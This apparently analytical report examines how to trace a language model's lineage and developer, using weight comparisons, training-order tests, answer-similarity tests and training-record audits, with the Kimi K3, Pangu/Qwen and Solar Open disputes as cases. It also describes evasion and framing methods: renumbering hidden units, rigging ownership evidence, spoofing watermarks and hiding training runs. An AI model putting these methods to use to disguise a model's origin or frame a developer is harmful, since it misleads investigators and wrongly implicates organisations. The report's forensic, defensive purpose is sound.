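Other people doubt that distillation explains K3's strength. 科技日报's *正听* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, cites the American researcher Nathan Lambert, who ridiculed the idea that Chinese laboratories build good models only by stealing intellectual property. It also points to K3's published design, which Moonshot says made training about 2.5 times more efficient than for Kimi K2. The design is a good argument against the claim that K3 is just a copy, since Moonshot couldn't have learned a new architecture from another model's answers, but Moonshot could still have trained K3 on Claude's answers.

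The evidence from K3's behaviour is mixed. It sometimes called itself Claude, which at most suggests distillation. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 was well behind the leading models in mathematics and hacking, and suggests this could be a sign of distillation. A distilled model might well be strongest in whatever its developer asked the teacher model about, and Anthropic said in February that Moonshot had concentrated on coding, tool use and data analysis. But a developer that cared most about coding would probably produce the same pattern without a teacher model.

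K3's weights are public, so researchers could try Rawat and colleagues' method on it, with an earlier Kimi model for comparison. However, the method failed without DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning, and Claude shows users only a summary of its reasoning. Anthropic has Claude's full reasoning, so it could run a better test than outsiders could. Even then, if the earlier Kimi model had also learned from Claude, the comparison would understate Claude's influence on K3.

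Moonshot probably trained on Claude's answers, but it has not been proven that it used Fable's or that K3 would have been much worse without them. Even if all of this were true, Anthropic would not be K3's developer.

### When a rival's traces become ordinary

Rawat and colleagues describe the ancestry of modern models as "heavily entangled". They trained their own student models partly because they couldn't rule out that existing models had already learned from one another. China, for its own purposes, says that American companies train on Chinese models too, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

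The more models share a trace, the weaker it is as evidence of where a model came from. Sounding like Claude would help identify an anonymous model if one model in a hundred did so, but would hardly narrow the search if 40 did. When a rival's style is this common, framing the rival is harder because investigators should no longer give the style much weight, but trying is also less risky. A developer who is caught with a suspicious number of Claude's habits in its model can say that they came from the web, from purchased data or from a careless contractor. Any of these might be true, and publishing the weights wouldn't settle the matter. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that a developer can release a model's weights without disclosing its data or its development history.

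Account records can separate deliberate collection from accidental contamination. A developer that picked up Claude's style from web pages would have had no reason to send Claude millions of requests through false accounts. The requests may also indicate what the developer wanted. Anthropic's records show huge numbers of repetitive prompts about coding and reasoning, which fit a company trying to improve its model. A developer that wanted its model to pass as Claude would have more use for ordinary conversations, where Claude's manner is most noticeable.

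This reply works best against industrial-scale distillation. If 32 answers can leave a measurable trace, a forger might need so few requests that they would go unnoticed among ordinary customers' requests. A developer can also avoid the teacher's logs by buying transcripts, as Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime did. If the rival has published its weights, as DeepSeek and Moonshot have, there may be no logs to check, because anyone can run the model on their own machines.

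## Evidence in the weights and in the order of training

A developer can copy the style of a rival's model by training on its answers, but this doesn't copy its weights. Investigators who have both models' weights can therefore tell, often with near certainty, whether one model was built from the other or only imitates it. Another test uses the order in which a model was trained on its data, and can identify a suspect model's ancestor without the suspect model's weights. But even a perfect test of ancestry doesn't show who trained a model, because anyone can build on weights that a rival has published.

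### Why separately trained models have unrelated weights

Before training starts, software sets a model's weights to random numbers. Training adjusts these numbers in small steps, so the finished weights still depend on their starting values.

This is easiest to see in a model's hidden units, the intermediate values that each layer computes. If you swapped the fifth unit with the 900th, along with their weights, the model would give the same answers, so nothing in the training data makes one numbering better than another. Suppose the fifth unit ends up responding to French text. In a model with a different random start, the unit that responds to French could be anywhere in the layer.

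Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, checked whether training on the same data would make two models look related. They trained two models of the same design on the same dataset, with different random starting weights and the data in a different order, and ran four tests at each of four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens. Each test gave a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match at least as closely as these two did. The 16 p-values ranged from 0.027 to 0.93, roughly what unrelated models should produce. Eighteen billion tokens is a short training run by modern standards, but *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) also reports that models with different random starting weights kept distinct fingerprints, even when they saw identical data in an identical order.

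### How a weight-based test works

Zhu and colleagues use the arbitrary numbering of hidden units to calculate a p-value. The tester first measures how similar model A's weights are to model B's, unit by unit. The tester then shuffles A's hidden units at random and measures the similarity again, doing this 99 times. If the models are unrelated, A's real numbering is as arbitrary as the shuffled ones, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of giving the highest of the 100 scores. If someone made B from A, the real numbering should score much higher than the shuffled ones, because each unit in B is an altered version of the unit with the same number in A.

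With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 0.01. A faster version pairs each unit in A with a similar unit in B and checks whether the paired units have the same numbers. For unrelated models the pairing is random, so the tester can calculate the p-value directly and combine the results from all the layers.

The researchers tried this on 21 models with the same design as Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama models. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all of them. One of the related models was Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as in its original training. The p-value was still below 10⁻³⁰⁰, too small for the software to represent.

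The test also helped settle the origin of Miqu, the model that leaked in 2024. Its weights matched those of Llama 2 70B with a similarly tiny p-value, whereas Llama 3.1 70B, an unrelated model of the same design, gave 0.571. A shared tokenizer couldn't explain this match, though it could have explained some of the earlier clues to Miqu's origin.

The p-value is valid whatever data the developers used and however B's developer trained B. So the developer of A can rely on the result without trusting B's developer. This rules out false matches due to similar data or distillation, but not deliberate copying. If someone copied a few of A's published weights into an otherwise separate model B, the two models would be dependent, and a test could correctly detect this without showing that most of B came from A.

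A developer can also easily evade the basic test by renumbering the hidden units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second test, which matches the units twice using two different sets of weights. Renumbering changes both matches in the same way, so they still agree if the models are related. This test worked on models with different designs, and even when the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch. It can also compare models layer by layer, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had probably used to create the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Its results behaved like p-values on 141 pairs of unrelated models, although they aren't exact p-values.

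Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compare the embeddings first. Their method works on models with different tokenizers because most tokenizers share many tokens. It classified every pair in the LeaFBench benchmark correctly. They count two models as related if they started from the same random initial weights, even if neither developer ever had the other's finished weights. Companies with different designs and software are unlikely to share a random start by coincidence, but two teams using the same public code could do so innocently.

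A positive result also doesn't show which model came first, or whether both were derived from a third model. Release dates and training records may establish this, though a company can keep a model private for months before releasing it.

Merged models, which combine the weights of several others, are harder to trace. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) describe a tool that estimates how much each parent model contributed. For one merge with a published recipe, it recovered the proportions to within 0.011. In a test on 15 real models, it found the right parent for all 13 whose parent was among the candidates, with no false positives in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. The researchers consider a false accusation worse than a missed match, so their tool gives no verdict when the evidence is ambiguous.

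### The training-order test

Comparing weights is impossible when the suspect model is available only through an online service. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed a test for this situation in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. It relies on models' tendency to memorize examples from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. A palimpsest is a reused manuscript page on which traces of the older writing survive, and a model similarly retains traces of the order of its training data.

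Suppose Alice trained a model on randomly shuffled data and suspects that Bob's model derives from it. She proceeds as follows:

1. She takes a random sample of her training examples and notes when her model saw each one.
2. She measures how probable Bob's model considers each example.
3. She adjusts for the fact that some text is easy for any model to predict, by subtracting the log-probability that an unrelated reference model gives the same example.
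4. She calculates the correlation between these adjusted scores and the training order.

The test uses Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the two rankings. If *d* is the difference between an example's two ranks and *n* is the number of examples, then, when there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Suppose Alice's model saw five examples in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and Bob's scores rank them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four of the ranks differ by one, so Σ*d*² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

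Five examples have 120 possible orders. If Bob's model is unrelated to Alice's, its scores are independent of her shuffle, so each order was equally likely. Eight of the 120 would have given a correlation of 0.8 or more, so the p-value is 8/120, or about 0.067. The false-positive rate is exact because Alice shuffled the examples at random, regardless of what they are about, how Bob trained his model, or whether he used similar data.

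With real models the correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. With 1,000 examples, an unrelated model would produce a correlation of at least 0.02 about a quarter of the time. With 100,000 examples, this would happen about once in eight billion tests.

The reference model makes a big difference. In one comparison using 20 million tokens, adding a good reference model lowered the p-value from 0.21 to 8 × 10⁻²⁰. The best reference models were trained on nearly the same data in a different order.

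Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose training order is known. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million, in nearly every case. The abstract counts six exceptions, but the detailed results contain seven. Four of the exceptions were small Pythia models. Three of these had become much worse at predicting ordinary text than the models they came from, so their developers had in effect hidden the connection by damaging the models. Six models trained in neither of the two Pythia data orders showed no significant match.

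The test also found an apparent labelling mistake. Pythia's developers had released a model they said they had trained on a deduplicated version of the dataset. Its answers showed no sign of that version's training order, but matched the order of the original dataset with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰. The mistake was presumably honest, and comparing the model's behaviour with its documentation would probably not have revealed it.

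Many services return only text, not token probabilities. Alice can then estimate the probabilities by sampling. With three million prompts and one sampled token for each, the test on OLMo gave a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is weaker but still useful evidence.

If Alice has only text that Bob's model wrote, her job is much harder. She can look for phrases in it that also occur in her training data and check whether they come disproportionately from late in training. This takes at least several hundred thousand tokens, even if Bob hasn't changed her model. She can also repeat the last part of her model's training with the data reshuffled, then compare how well the original and the retrained copies predict Bob's text. In small models this gave p-values below 0.001 from just 320 tokens, but it worked poorly once Bob had fine-tuned on even 1% as many documents as Alice used in pretraining. The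 second method could help a developer who finds suspicious text online, but few would want to repeat part of a large model's training to check a social media post.

### Tests that compare answers

An outsider who has neither the weights nor the training order can still compare the models' answers. The test by Nikolić and colleagues checks how often two models choose the same next token. On over 600 models, 90% to 95% of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the real ones. None of the models had more than four billion parameters, so these figures may not apply to the largest models.

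Zhang and colleagues report that on a benchmark of 770 model pairs, Stemma, the test based on shared wrong answers, found 87.8% of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 19.4% for the test by Nikolić and colleagues. Much of this gap arose because many comparisons used plain text for one model and a chat template for the other, which can change a model's next token even when its underlying answer is the same. When both models received plain text, the older test was slightly better at ranking pairs overall, though Stemma still found more related pairs at the 1% false-positive rate.

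Zhang and colleagues warn against using Stemma as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement. Even a 1% false-positive rate would produce about ten false matches in a search through 1,000 unrelated models.

A more basic problem is that separately trained models can behave very similarly. Nikolić and colleagues had warned that this could happen with models trained on similar data. Kuditipudi and colleagues then found an example by comparing Pythia 1.4B with several other models:

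| Model compared with Pythia 1.4B | Relationship | Identical next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| General fine-tune | Descendant | 82.1% |
| Pythia 1.4B deduped | Separate training run on similar data | 79.8% |
| Fine-tune on Lamini documentation | Descendant | 77.1% |
| Phi-2 | Unrelated, highest of ten controls | 64.5% |

The separately trained model agreed with Pythia 1.4B more often than one of its real descendants did. With the original study's controls, the test would have given a p-value of about 0.00001, wrongly indicating that the two Pythia models were related. The error came from the controls, none of which had such similar training data. The test is only as reliable as its controls, and outsiders often can't tell whether those are suitable because they don't know what data a suspect's developer used.

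Using a different measure, Zhu and colleagues similarly found that Amber's predictions were closer to Llama 2's than Code Llama's were, even though Code Llama derives from Llama 2 and Amber is unrelated to it. So the similarity of two models' answers is not a reliable guide to whether their weights are related.

### The dispute over Pangu Pro and Qwen

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model. Four days later, an analysis on GitHub alleged that Huawei had built it by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, according to a TMTPost article by zhangxinyue (2025). Upcycling means turning a smaller model into a larger one by reusing its weights and training further.

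The accusers, writing as the Honest AGI Community, set out their evidence in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025). They measured the spread of the weights in each of the four attention matrices in every layer, which gave four curves per model, running from the first layer to the last. They then put the curves on a common scale and correlated Pangu's with Qwen's. The four correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927. Most of the other pairs of models they tested scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

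Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied that it had developed the model itself and trained it from scratch on Huawei's Ascend hardware, The Decoder reported. The lab denied that it had continued training another company's model. It said the model referenced other open-source code, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. A model can use someone else's code and still be trained from scratch. However, using Ascend hardware doesn't rule out copying, because Huawei could have continued training Qwen's weights on its own chips.

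The analysis later disappeared from GitHub. Bin Adil and Aamir say the international press covered the dispute while no neutral party could rerun the analysis. They also recall that people argued for days about the figure of 0.927 before seeing it next to the scores of unrelated models.

That comparison makes 0.927 look suspicious, but it isn't conclusive. The accusers sampled only 12 models, far too few to support their claim that such a close match was extremely unlikely to arise independently. Some pairs within the Qwen family scored as high as 0.9. If separately trained models from one company can score that high because they share a design and training methods, a model from another company that adopted similar methods might too.

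The statistic also has no built-in source of randomness like Alice's shuffle. It compares curves that tend to change gradually from layer to layer, and two curves that both rise steadily will correlate strongly whatever the cause. So 0.927 can't be converted into the probability that Huawei is innocent, or even into a reliable false-positive rate.

Zhang and Goldstein later found that the method was 99.6% accurate on LeaFBench, so it is good at detecting ordinary cases of descent. But Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, found that the method's scores for independently trained models overlapped with those for models of different sizes from the same series. A high score could therefore reflect shared weights or a shared training recipe.

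Yoon and colleagues also found that the spread of weights outside the attention matrices was similar in Pangu and Qwen, and that their method gave similar curves for a known case of upcycling within the Qwen family. Pangu's different tokenizer doesn't clear Huawei, because a developer can replace a tokenizer. The evidence justified an investigation but didn't prove the accusation. A test that matches individual weights would be much more informative, and Zhang and Goldstein designed one to detect upcycling and other kinds of reuse.

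### Solar Open and a misleading cosine

A similar dispute arose in January 2026 over Solar Open, a model from the South Korean company Upstage. Upstage denied an accusation that it had derived the model from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. The contested evidence was a high cosine similarity between the two models' normalisation weights, which rescale the values passing through a layer and make up a tiny fraction of a model's weights.

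Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It's a poor way to compare normalisation weights because developers usually start them all at 1, and they often remain positive and fairly close together. For example, the lists (1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 only because all their numbers are near 1. Their correlation, which is calculated after subtracting each list's average, is zero.

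A cosine of 0.99 between two models' normalisation weights is weak evidence of descent unless unrelated models score much lower. Yoon and colleagues avoided this mistake in the Pangu case by subtracting the average before comparing their curves. They also left out normalisation weights because these are easy to manipulate.

Other measures can mislead in the same way. *FNF* (2026) reports that centered kernel alignment, a common way to compare the internal activity of two models, gave consistently high scores even to clearly unrelated models. Anyone who reports a similarity score should therefore also report scores from the same measure for models known to be unrelated, preferably with similar designs and training data.

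### Private weights and public training orders

Comparing weights requires access to the weights of both models. If someone suspects that an anonymous model derives from Qwen or Llama, they can download the possible ancestor and check. If they suspect Claude or GPT, only Anthropic or OpenAI, or an outsider given access by the company, can run the test. A company that announces a match with its private weights may be right, but the public could not check the claim.

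The training-order test has the same problem, because developers rarely publish their training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the training order for only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. A third party could then check the result without seeing the rest.

However, publishing the order makes a match less informative. The test shows that the suspect depends on Alice's training run, which includes the order of her data. If that order is public, someone could train a new model on the same examples in the same order, and the new model would probably show the same correlation without containing any of Alice's weights. A developer might do this to reproduce published research, or to make the model look like Alice's.

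The weights could distinguish this imitation from a real descendant. *Transformers Are Born Biased* reports that models initialised differently keep different fingerprints even when trained on identical data in an identical order. So an investigator who finds a training-order match with a public dataset should also compare the weights, if they can get them. Imitation is a much less plausible explanation if Alice kept her order secret until after Bob released his model, though she would need to show that she hadn't chosen the order afterwards to fit his model's answers.

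### Lineage and authorship

At best, these tests establish lineage, and a model's ancestor may have a different developer. Suppose a government laboratory secretly downloads the weights of Alibaba's Qwen, trains them further on military data and removes every mention of its own work. If the model leaks, a good weight comparison will correctly show that it descends from Qwen, but anyone who concludes that Alibaba trained the leaked model will blame the wrong organisation.

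The laboratory wouldn't have to forge anything, because its model would actually be built from Alibaba's weights. Those weights would remain recognizable after extensive further training, as Llama 2's did in Llemma. Even if the laboratory chose Qwen only because it was good and free, the choice would leave a misleading trail. A more reliable lineage test would make that trail more convincing to someone who confused lineage with authorship.

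Composer 2, for example, is an ordinary commercial product whose weights descend from Kimi K2.5, but Cursor did a large share of the training. If the model had leaked without a name, a weight comparison would have pointed to Moonshot and given no direct indication that Cursor was involved. Likewise, even if the accusation about Pangu were true, Huawei would still have done a great deal of its own training, for which it reported using 13 trillion tokens.

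Investigators can learn something about the second developer by subtracting the ancestor's weights from the suspect's, which leaves the changes made by later training. Bin Adil and Aamir note that changes from different fine-tuning runs are nearly unrelated, which allows their tool to work out which models were combined in a merge. If the secret laboratory had also released another model that reused some of the same fine-tuned weights, the shared changes could connect the two models. If it had released nothing, investigators would have no model to compare and would have to look for the computers, data and people behind the later training.

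## False accusations and how a wrongly named developer can clear itself

A developer falsely accused of copying admits making the model and only has to show that it wasn't derived from the accuser's. Huawei and Upstage had to show the same thing in the disputes over their models. Clearing itself is much harder for the victim of a false flag, which has to show that it didn't make the model at all.

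### How an accuser can rig an ownership test

In many ownership tests, the accuser gives a judge a set of inputs and its own model's unusual answers to them. If the suspect model gives enough of the same answers, the judge concludes that it is a copy. The trick of teaching a model to answer "Deutsch" instead of "German" works this way.

The judge checks whether the suspect matches the evidence, but not how the accuser made the evidence. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a dishonest accuser can exploit this by looking for inputs that most models get wrong in the same way, whereas an honest one uses answers that only its own model and its copies would give. Such inputs exist for image classifiers, because a picture can be altered so that people still recognise it but a classifier mislabels it, and the same picture often fools classifiers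 that other people trained separately.

The researchers surveyed 16 schemes and attacked six. Three of these train a watermark into the model (Adi, EWE and Li), one alters a few of the answers a service gives (DAWN), and two extract a fingerprint from a finished model (Lukas and DI). The accuser had to fix its evidence before the suspect model existed, so it knew nothing about that model's weights or design. But it had training images of the same kind as the suspect's, which an accuser might not be able to get if the suspect's developer used rare or private data.

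The outcome also depends on how much agreement the judge requires. A strict judge could require at least as much as the least similar known copy shows. A more practical judge would set the threshold halfway between known copies and unrelated models, so that a thief can't escape by altering a copy slightly. The table gives results for a classifier of small photographs that shared neither design nor training images with the accuser's model.

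| Scheme | Halfway threshold | Strict threshold | Suspect's agreement with the false evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | 29.0% | 48.0% | 94.3% |
| EWE | 32.9% | 64.0% | 69.3% |
| Li | 61.5% | 100% | 94.3% |
| DAWN | 38.5% | 76.0% | 69.3% |
| Lukas | 57.5% | 87.0% | 94.3% |

DI uses a different kind of score, and the false claim beat both of its thresholds. Across seven such settings, false claims succeeded against all six schemes at the halfway threshold, and in 35 of the 42 cases at the strict threshold. Six of the seven failures were against Li, whose strict threshold was usually 100%. At that level, a real thief could have escaped by changing the copy's answer to a single picture.

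Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, one of the seven suspects, matched the false evidence about 68% of the time. The accuser doesn't need a very good model. At the halfway threshold in the experiments with small photographs, an accuser whose model had 75% accuracy could falsely claim a model with 86.3% accuracy.

Fingerprints for language models can have the same weakness if the accuser chooses the inputs. *SELF* (2025) describes an attack on a fingerprint called HuRef that made Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B falsely appear closely related to Meta's Llama 2 7B without changing either model. *SELF* proposes a fingerprint that depends only on the weights, so the accuser has no inputs to choose. This fingerprint clearly distinguished unrelated models.

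### Defences and their costs

The easiest defence is to make accusers register their evidence in advance. The accuser computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the evidence but doesn't reveal it, and has a trusted third party timestamp the hash. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) explains why its own method of marking language models needs this step. Without it, a claimant could query a model first, then choose a way of reading the answers that spells out the claimant's name, even if nobody had marked the model.

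Registration doesn't prevent the attack by Liu and colleagues, who assumed it from the start, because evidence that fits nearly every model will also fit models that don't exist yet. They also noted that, to their knowledge, nobody had timestamped any existing model, so an accuser could still tailor evidence to one.

A judge can catch evidence that would make any model look like a copy by training several unrelated models and testing the evidence on them. If they all appear to be copies, the evidence is worthless. The judge has to pay for this training and must limit how many claims each accuser can bring, since an accuser who files enough of them could learn to make false evidence that passes the test. The test also depends on registration, because without it an accuser could tailor evidence to one suspect, and that evidence would look genuine because it wouldn't fit the judge's models.

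Alternatively, the judge can generate the evidence. The judge can wait for a dispute before doing this for a fingerprint, but has to supply the inputs for a watermark before the developer finishes training. Every developer would therefore have to involve the judge in every model, although few models end up in a dispute. A cryptographic proof that the accuser followed the rules would avoid this, but for a fingerprint it would have to cover the training of the accuser's model, which would take an enormous amount of computation, and for a watermark it couldn't show that the accuser had chosen the first inputs honestly.

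Developers can also train their models to resist misleading pictures. In one experiment, this reduced agreement with the false evidence from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is still above Adi's halfway threshold. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and such training takes three to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attributes false accusations to tests that accept any resemblance between two models' answers. An accuser can exploit such a test by choosing pictures so easy that every model gives nearly the same answer. In the paper's alternative, the accuser first registers a specific pattern, such as a logo made of 256 black and white squares, together with test pictures that make its own model's outputs reproduce that pattern. The suspect model counts as a copy only if it gets at most 31.6% of the squares wrong. An unrelated model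 should get about half of them wrong, and would match closely enough to be counted as a copy by chance about once in a billion tries.

In a later version of *FIT-Print* (2025), the method recognised all 48 copies and gave no false alarms in 144 checks of independent models. Two older methods gave false alarms in over 30% of those checks. The independent models still didn't match when tested against false claims designed to beat the method.

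This is encouraging but not conclusive. Zero false alarms in 144 checks is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 2%. The one-in-a-billion figure assumes that the test pictures are random, but a dishonest accuser would not choose them at random. The researchers have not proved that a cleverer false claim must fail. They worked mainly with small image classifiers, and their only language models were GPT-2 and BERT, which are tiny by current standards. The method also needs a trusted registry, which doesn't exist yet.

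*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different lie, the false claim that one's model is the parent of somebody else's. For example, someone might present the child's real grandparent as its parent, and the grandparent would pass many similarity tests. The method builds a third model from the difference between the supposed parent's weights and the child's, then gives all three models the same inputs. If the claim is true, the knowledge in the child and the third model should together account for the knowledge in the parent.

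In the researchers' tests, a true parent and child scored higher than a false pair 97.7% of the time for models based on Llama 3, and between 95.2% and 99.9% of the time for three families of image models. The judge still has to choose a threshold, so these figures aren't error rates. The judge also needs both models' weights, and the method assumes that the accuser can't forge the parent's records. The false parents in the tests were mainly close relatives of the child, not models built to pass as its parent.

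### Forged watermarks

A forger who collects enough of a provider's watermarked text can learn to imitate the watermark without the key. But Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues found in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) that such forgeries leave their own traces.

The watermark's favoured tokens depend on the tokens just before them. The real system can identify the favoured tokens after any sequence, however rare. The forger has learned them only for sequences that were common enough in the collected text, so favoured tokens in forged text appear disproportionately in common phrases. The test measures how strongly favoured tokens correlate with common phrases. Genuine text can show some correlation too, so the provider's model also generates new text from the same openings for comparison.

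When set to give false alarms on 1% of genuine texts, the test detected at least 91% of forgeries given 3,000 tokens, but only 16% to 62% given 500. It wouldn't be much use for a single social media post, though an investigator can combine several texts from one source. The test can't help if the watermark key has leaked, and the researchers think that a forger who learned the watermark more adaptively might avoid leaving the traces it relies on.

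One of the two forgery methods in the study was to train a model on watermarked text. Ordinary distillation from a watermarked teacher also does this, so it would probably leave similar traces. A provider could use the test to argue that a suspicious text came from an imitator's model and not its own, but the result wouldn't show that the imitator meant to frame anyone. An outside examiner should repeat the test, because the provider has a stake in the result and is the only one with the key.

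### Why "not ours" is harder to prove than "ours"

Proving that a developer did not train a model is harder than proving that it did, which takes only one good record that matches the model. A wrongly named developer has to show that none of its training runs produced the model, including any it might have kept secret. An inspector could verify every record the developer hands over and still not know whether one is missing.

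A developer can hash a model's weights, sign the hash with a private key and have it timestamped. Anyone with the same file can later confirm that the holder of the key had endorsed it by that date. This is good evidence of ownership, although a developer could also sign weights it had downloaded. A missing signature is hardly evidence that a developer didn't make a model, because nobody running a secret program would sign its models. Changing a single weight also changes the hash, so a slightly altered copy of a signed model won't match the signed hash.

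An inspector learns more from a private comparison, because weight-based tests can recognise a model after a lot of further training, but someone needs access to the weights. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) says its weight-based method suits cases where developers have to submit their models or a trusted platform already holds them. It also proposes, as theoretical options, using a trusted third party or a zero-knowledge proof, which would establish the result without revealing the weights. At best, a private comparison shows that the suspect model doesn't descend from any of the weights the laboratory presented.

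A developer can also timestamp hashes of its training records, including the data, the code and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). This stops it from rewriting the records after an accusation. The timestamps don't show that the records were true when they were made, or that they cover every run.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe how an inspector could check whether such records are true. The developer hands over the data, code and checkpoints for a model, and the inspector runs three kinds of check:

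- The inspector repeats a few stretches of the training and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints. They should be very close, though small differences between chips prevent an exact match.
- Because models remember recent training data best, each checkpoint should be unusually good at predicting the data that came immediately before it. A checkpoint that the developer made up won't show this pattern.
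- The developer has to derive the model's random starting weights and the order of its data from a hash of the whole dataset. If the developer later substitutes even one example, the order changes completely and no longer fits the checkpoints.

The second and third checks use about 1.3% as much computation as the original training if the inspector samples 1% of the data. Repeating stretches of training takes additional computation and requires hardware that can reproduce the developer's training.

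These checks build on an earlier scheme called proof of learning, which researchers had learned to cheat. Liu and colleagues cite work in which researchers forged a valid proof with less computation than the original training took. Other forgers joined two training runs together or made up the checkpoints between them. Choi and colleagues detected both tricks in experiments with a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They describe their checks as an opening proposal and don't claim that they are provably secure.

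The checks are weakest against data that the developer leaves out of the records. The memory check can't help, because the inspector doesn't know what to look for. Repeating the training did reveal a difference when researchers secretly added 5% computer code to one stretch of ordinary web text, but the inspector can realistically repeat only a few stretches and could easily miss a modest addition in a single one. This method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which many developers now use extensively after pretraining.

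A proof of training data can show that a particular run produced a particular model, but it can't rule out small amounts of undisclosed data in that run or provide any information about other runs.

### A leaked model that names laboratory A

Suppose a leaked model's outputs name laboratory A as its creator. The model also uses A's tokenizer, and its writing resembles that of A's chatbot. A says the model is a forgery. It agrees to an inspection, which a state might refuse, but won't publish its own weights.

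A first gives the inspector a hash of every set of weights it admits to having, including checkpoints. The inspector chooses the tests and the unrelated control models before seeing any of A's weights. This prevents A from changing its list, and the inspector from changing the tests, once results come in. The comparison then runs on an isolated computer that both sides trust, as Choi and colleagues suggest for their own checks, and only the results leave that computer. The inspector should compare individual weights, because a forger could have copied the tokenizer and the style.

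A might hand over the wrong weights, so the inspector checks that they give the same answers as A's public service gave before the leak. For an internal model that no outsider has used, no such answers exist, so the inspector would have to rely on earlier timestamps and a proof of training data.

If the weights match, the leaked model probably descends from A's, though someone could have stolen A's weights and trained them further. If nothing matches, the leaked model probably doesn't descend from any model A presented, but A might have trained it in a separate run that it left off the list.

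The inspector can look for a training run missing from A's records by comparing those records with A's computing capacity. Suppose A's chips could have provided 100 million hours of computation over the relevant period, and A's verified records account for 96 million. If pretraining the leaked model would have taken 10 million hours, the remaining 4 million weren't enough, so A can't have pretrained it on those chips, assuming the figures are right.

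However, A might have downloaded another developer's model and fine-tuned it in 20,000 hours, which is 0.5% of the unexplained time. Ruling this out would require records that account for more than 99.98% of A's capacity, and few organisations keep records that precise. A could also have rented chips from someone else. The inspection could therefore clear A of pretraining the model on its own chips but not of fine-tuning it.

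Evidence about another developer might help A more than A's own records do. If the leaked weights descend from a model that laboratory B has published, B probably did the pretraining, and the only remaining question is who fine-tuned the model. If a third laboratory then produced valid training records that ended in exactly the leaked weights, A would no longer need to account for all its computing time. But a forger who had framed A would be very unlikely to hand over those records.

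## How much a clue is worth when it may have been planted

When a leaked model's output names laboratory A as its developer, A may have made it, but another developer, B, could have planted the same clues to frame A. How strongly the clues point to A depends on how likely B was to try this and how likely B was to succeed. Investigators can seldom measure B's intentions, but they can often find out how hard a clue is to fake, which matters more.

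### The likelihood ratio

A clue's strength is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the clue if developer A made the model divided by the probability of seeing it if developer B did. If 90% of A's models have some trait and 2% of B's do, the ratio is 0.9/0.02, or 45. An investigator multiplies the odds on A, based on everything else known about the case, by this ratio. If A and B seemed equally likely at first, the odds become 45 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

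The 2% covers coincidence and innocent causes, such as text that both developers took from the web. If B may have planted the trait, there is another way for it to appear in B's model. Let

- *p* be the probability that the clue appears if A made the model,
- *q* the probability that it appears in B's model when B hasn't tried to plant it,
- *f* the probability that B, if it made the model, tried to plant the clue,
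- *s* the probability that the clue appears when B tries.

The likelihood ratio is then

*p* / ((1 − *f*)*q* + *fs*).

Suppose there is a 30% chance that B tried, and that such attempts work 95% of the time. The denominator is then 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.95, or 0.299, so the ratio falls from 45 to about 3. Starting from even odds, the probability that A made the model is 75%, down from 98%.

Forgery accounts for 0.285 of that 0.299, so showing that the trait is rare hardly helps. If no innocent model had it, *q* would be zero and the ratio would still be only 0.9/0.285, or about 3.2. In general, the ratio can never exceed *p*/(*fs*), however rare the trait is.

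DNA evidence has a similar limit. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match once in 10,000 comparisons, a reported match has a ratio of at most about 10,000, even if only one person in a billion shares the DNA profile. In *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, Thompson and Newman (2015) asked 541 people to judge a hypothetical trial and estimate the chance of each of three ways a match could incriminate an innocent person: coincidence, laboratory error and a frame-up. Participants gave DNA evidence a weight consistent with their own estimates, but gave shoeprints too little weight. On a British scale quoted in the paper, a ratio between 10 and 100 gives "moderate support" and one below 10 gives "weak or limited" support. The possibility of planting therefore reduces the clue about A from moderate to weak.

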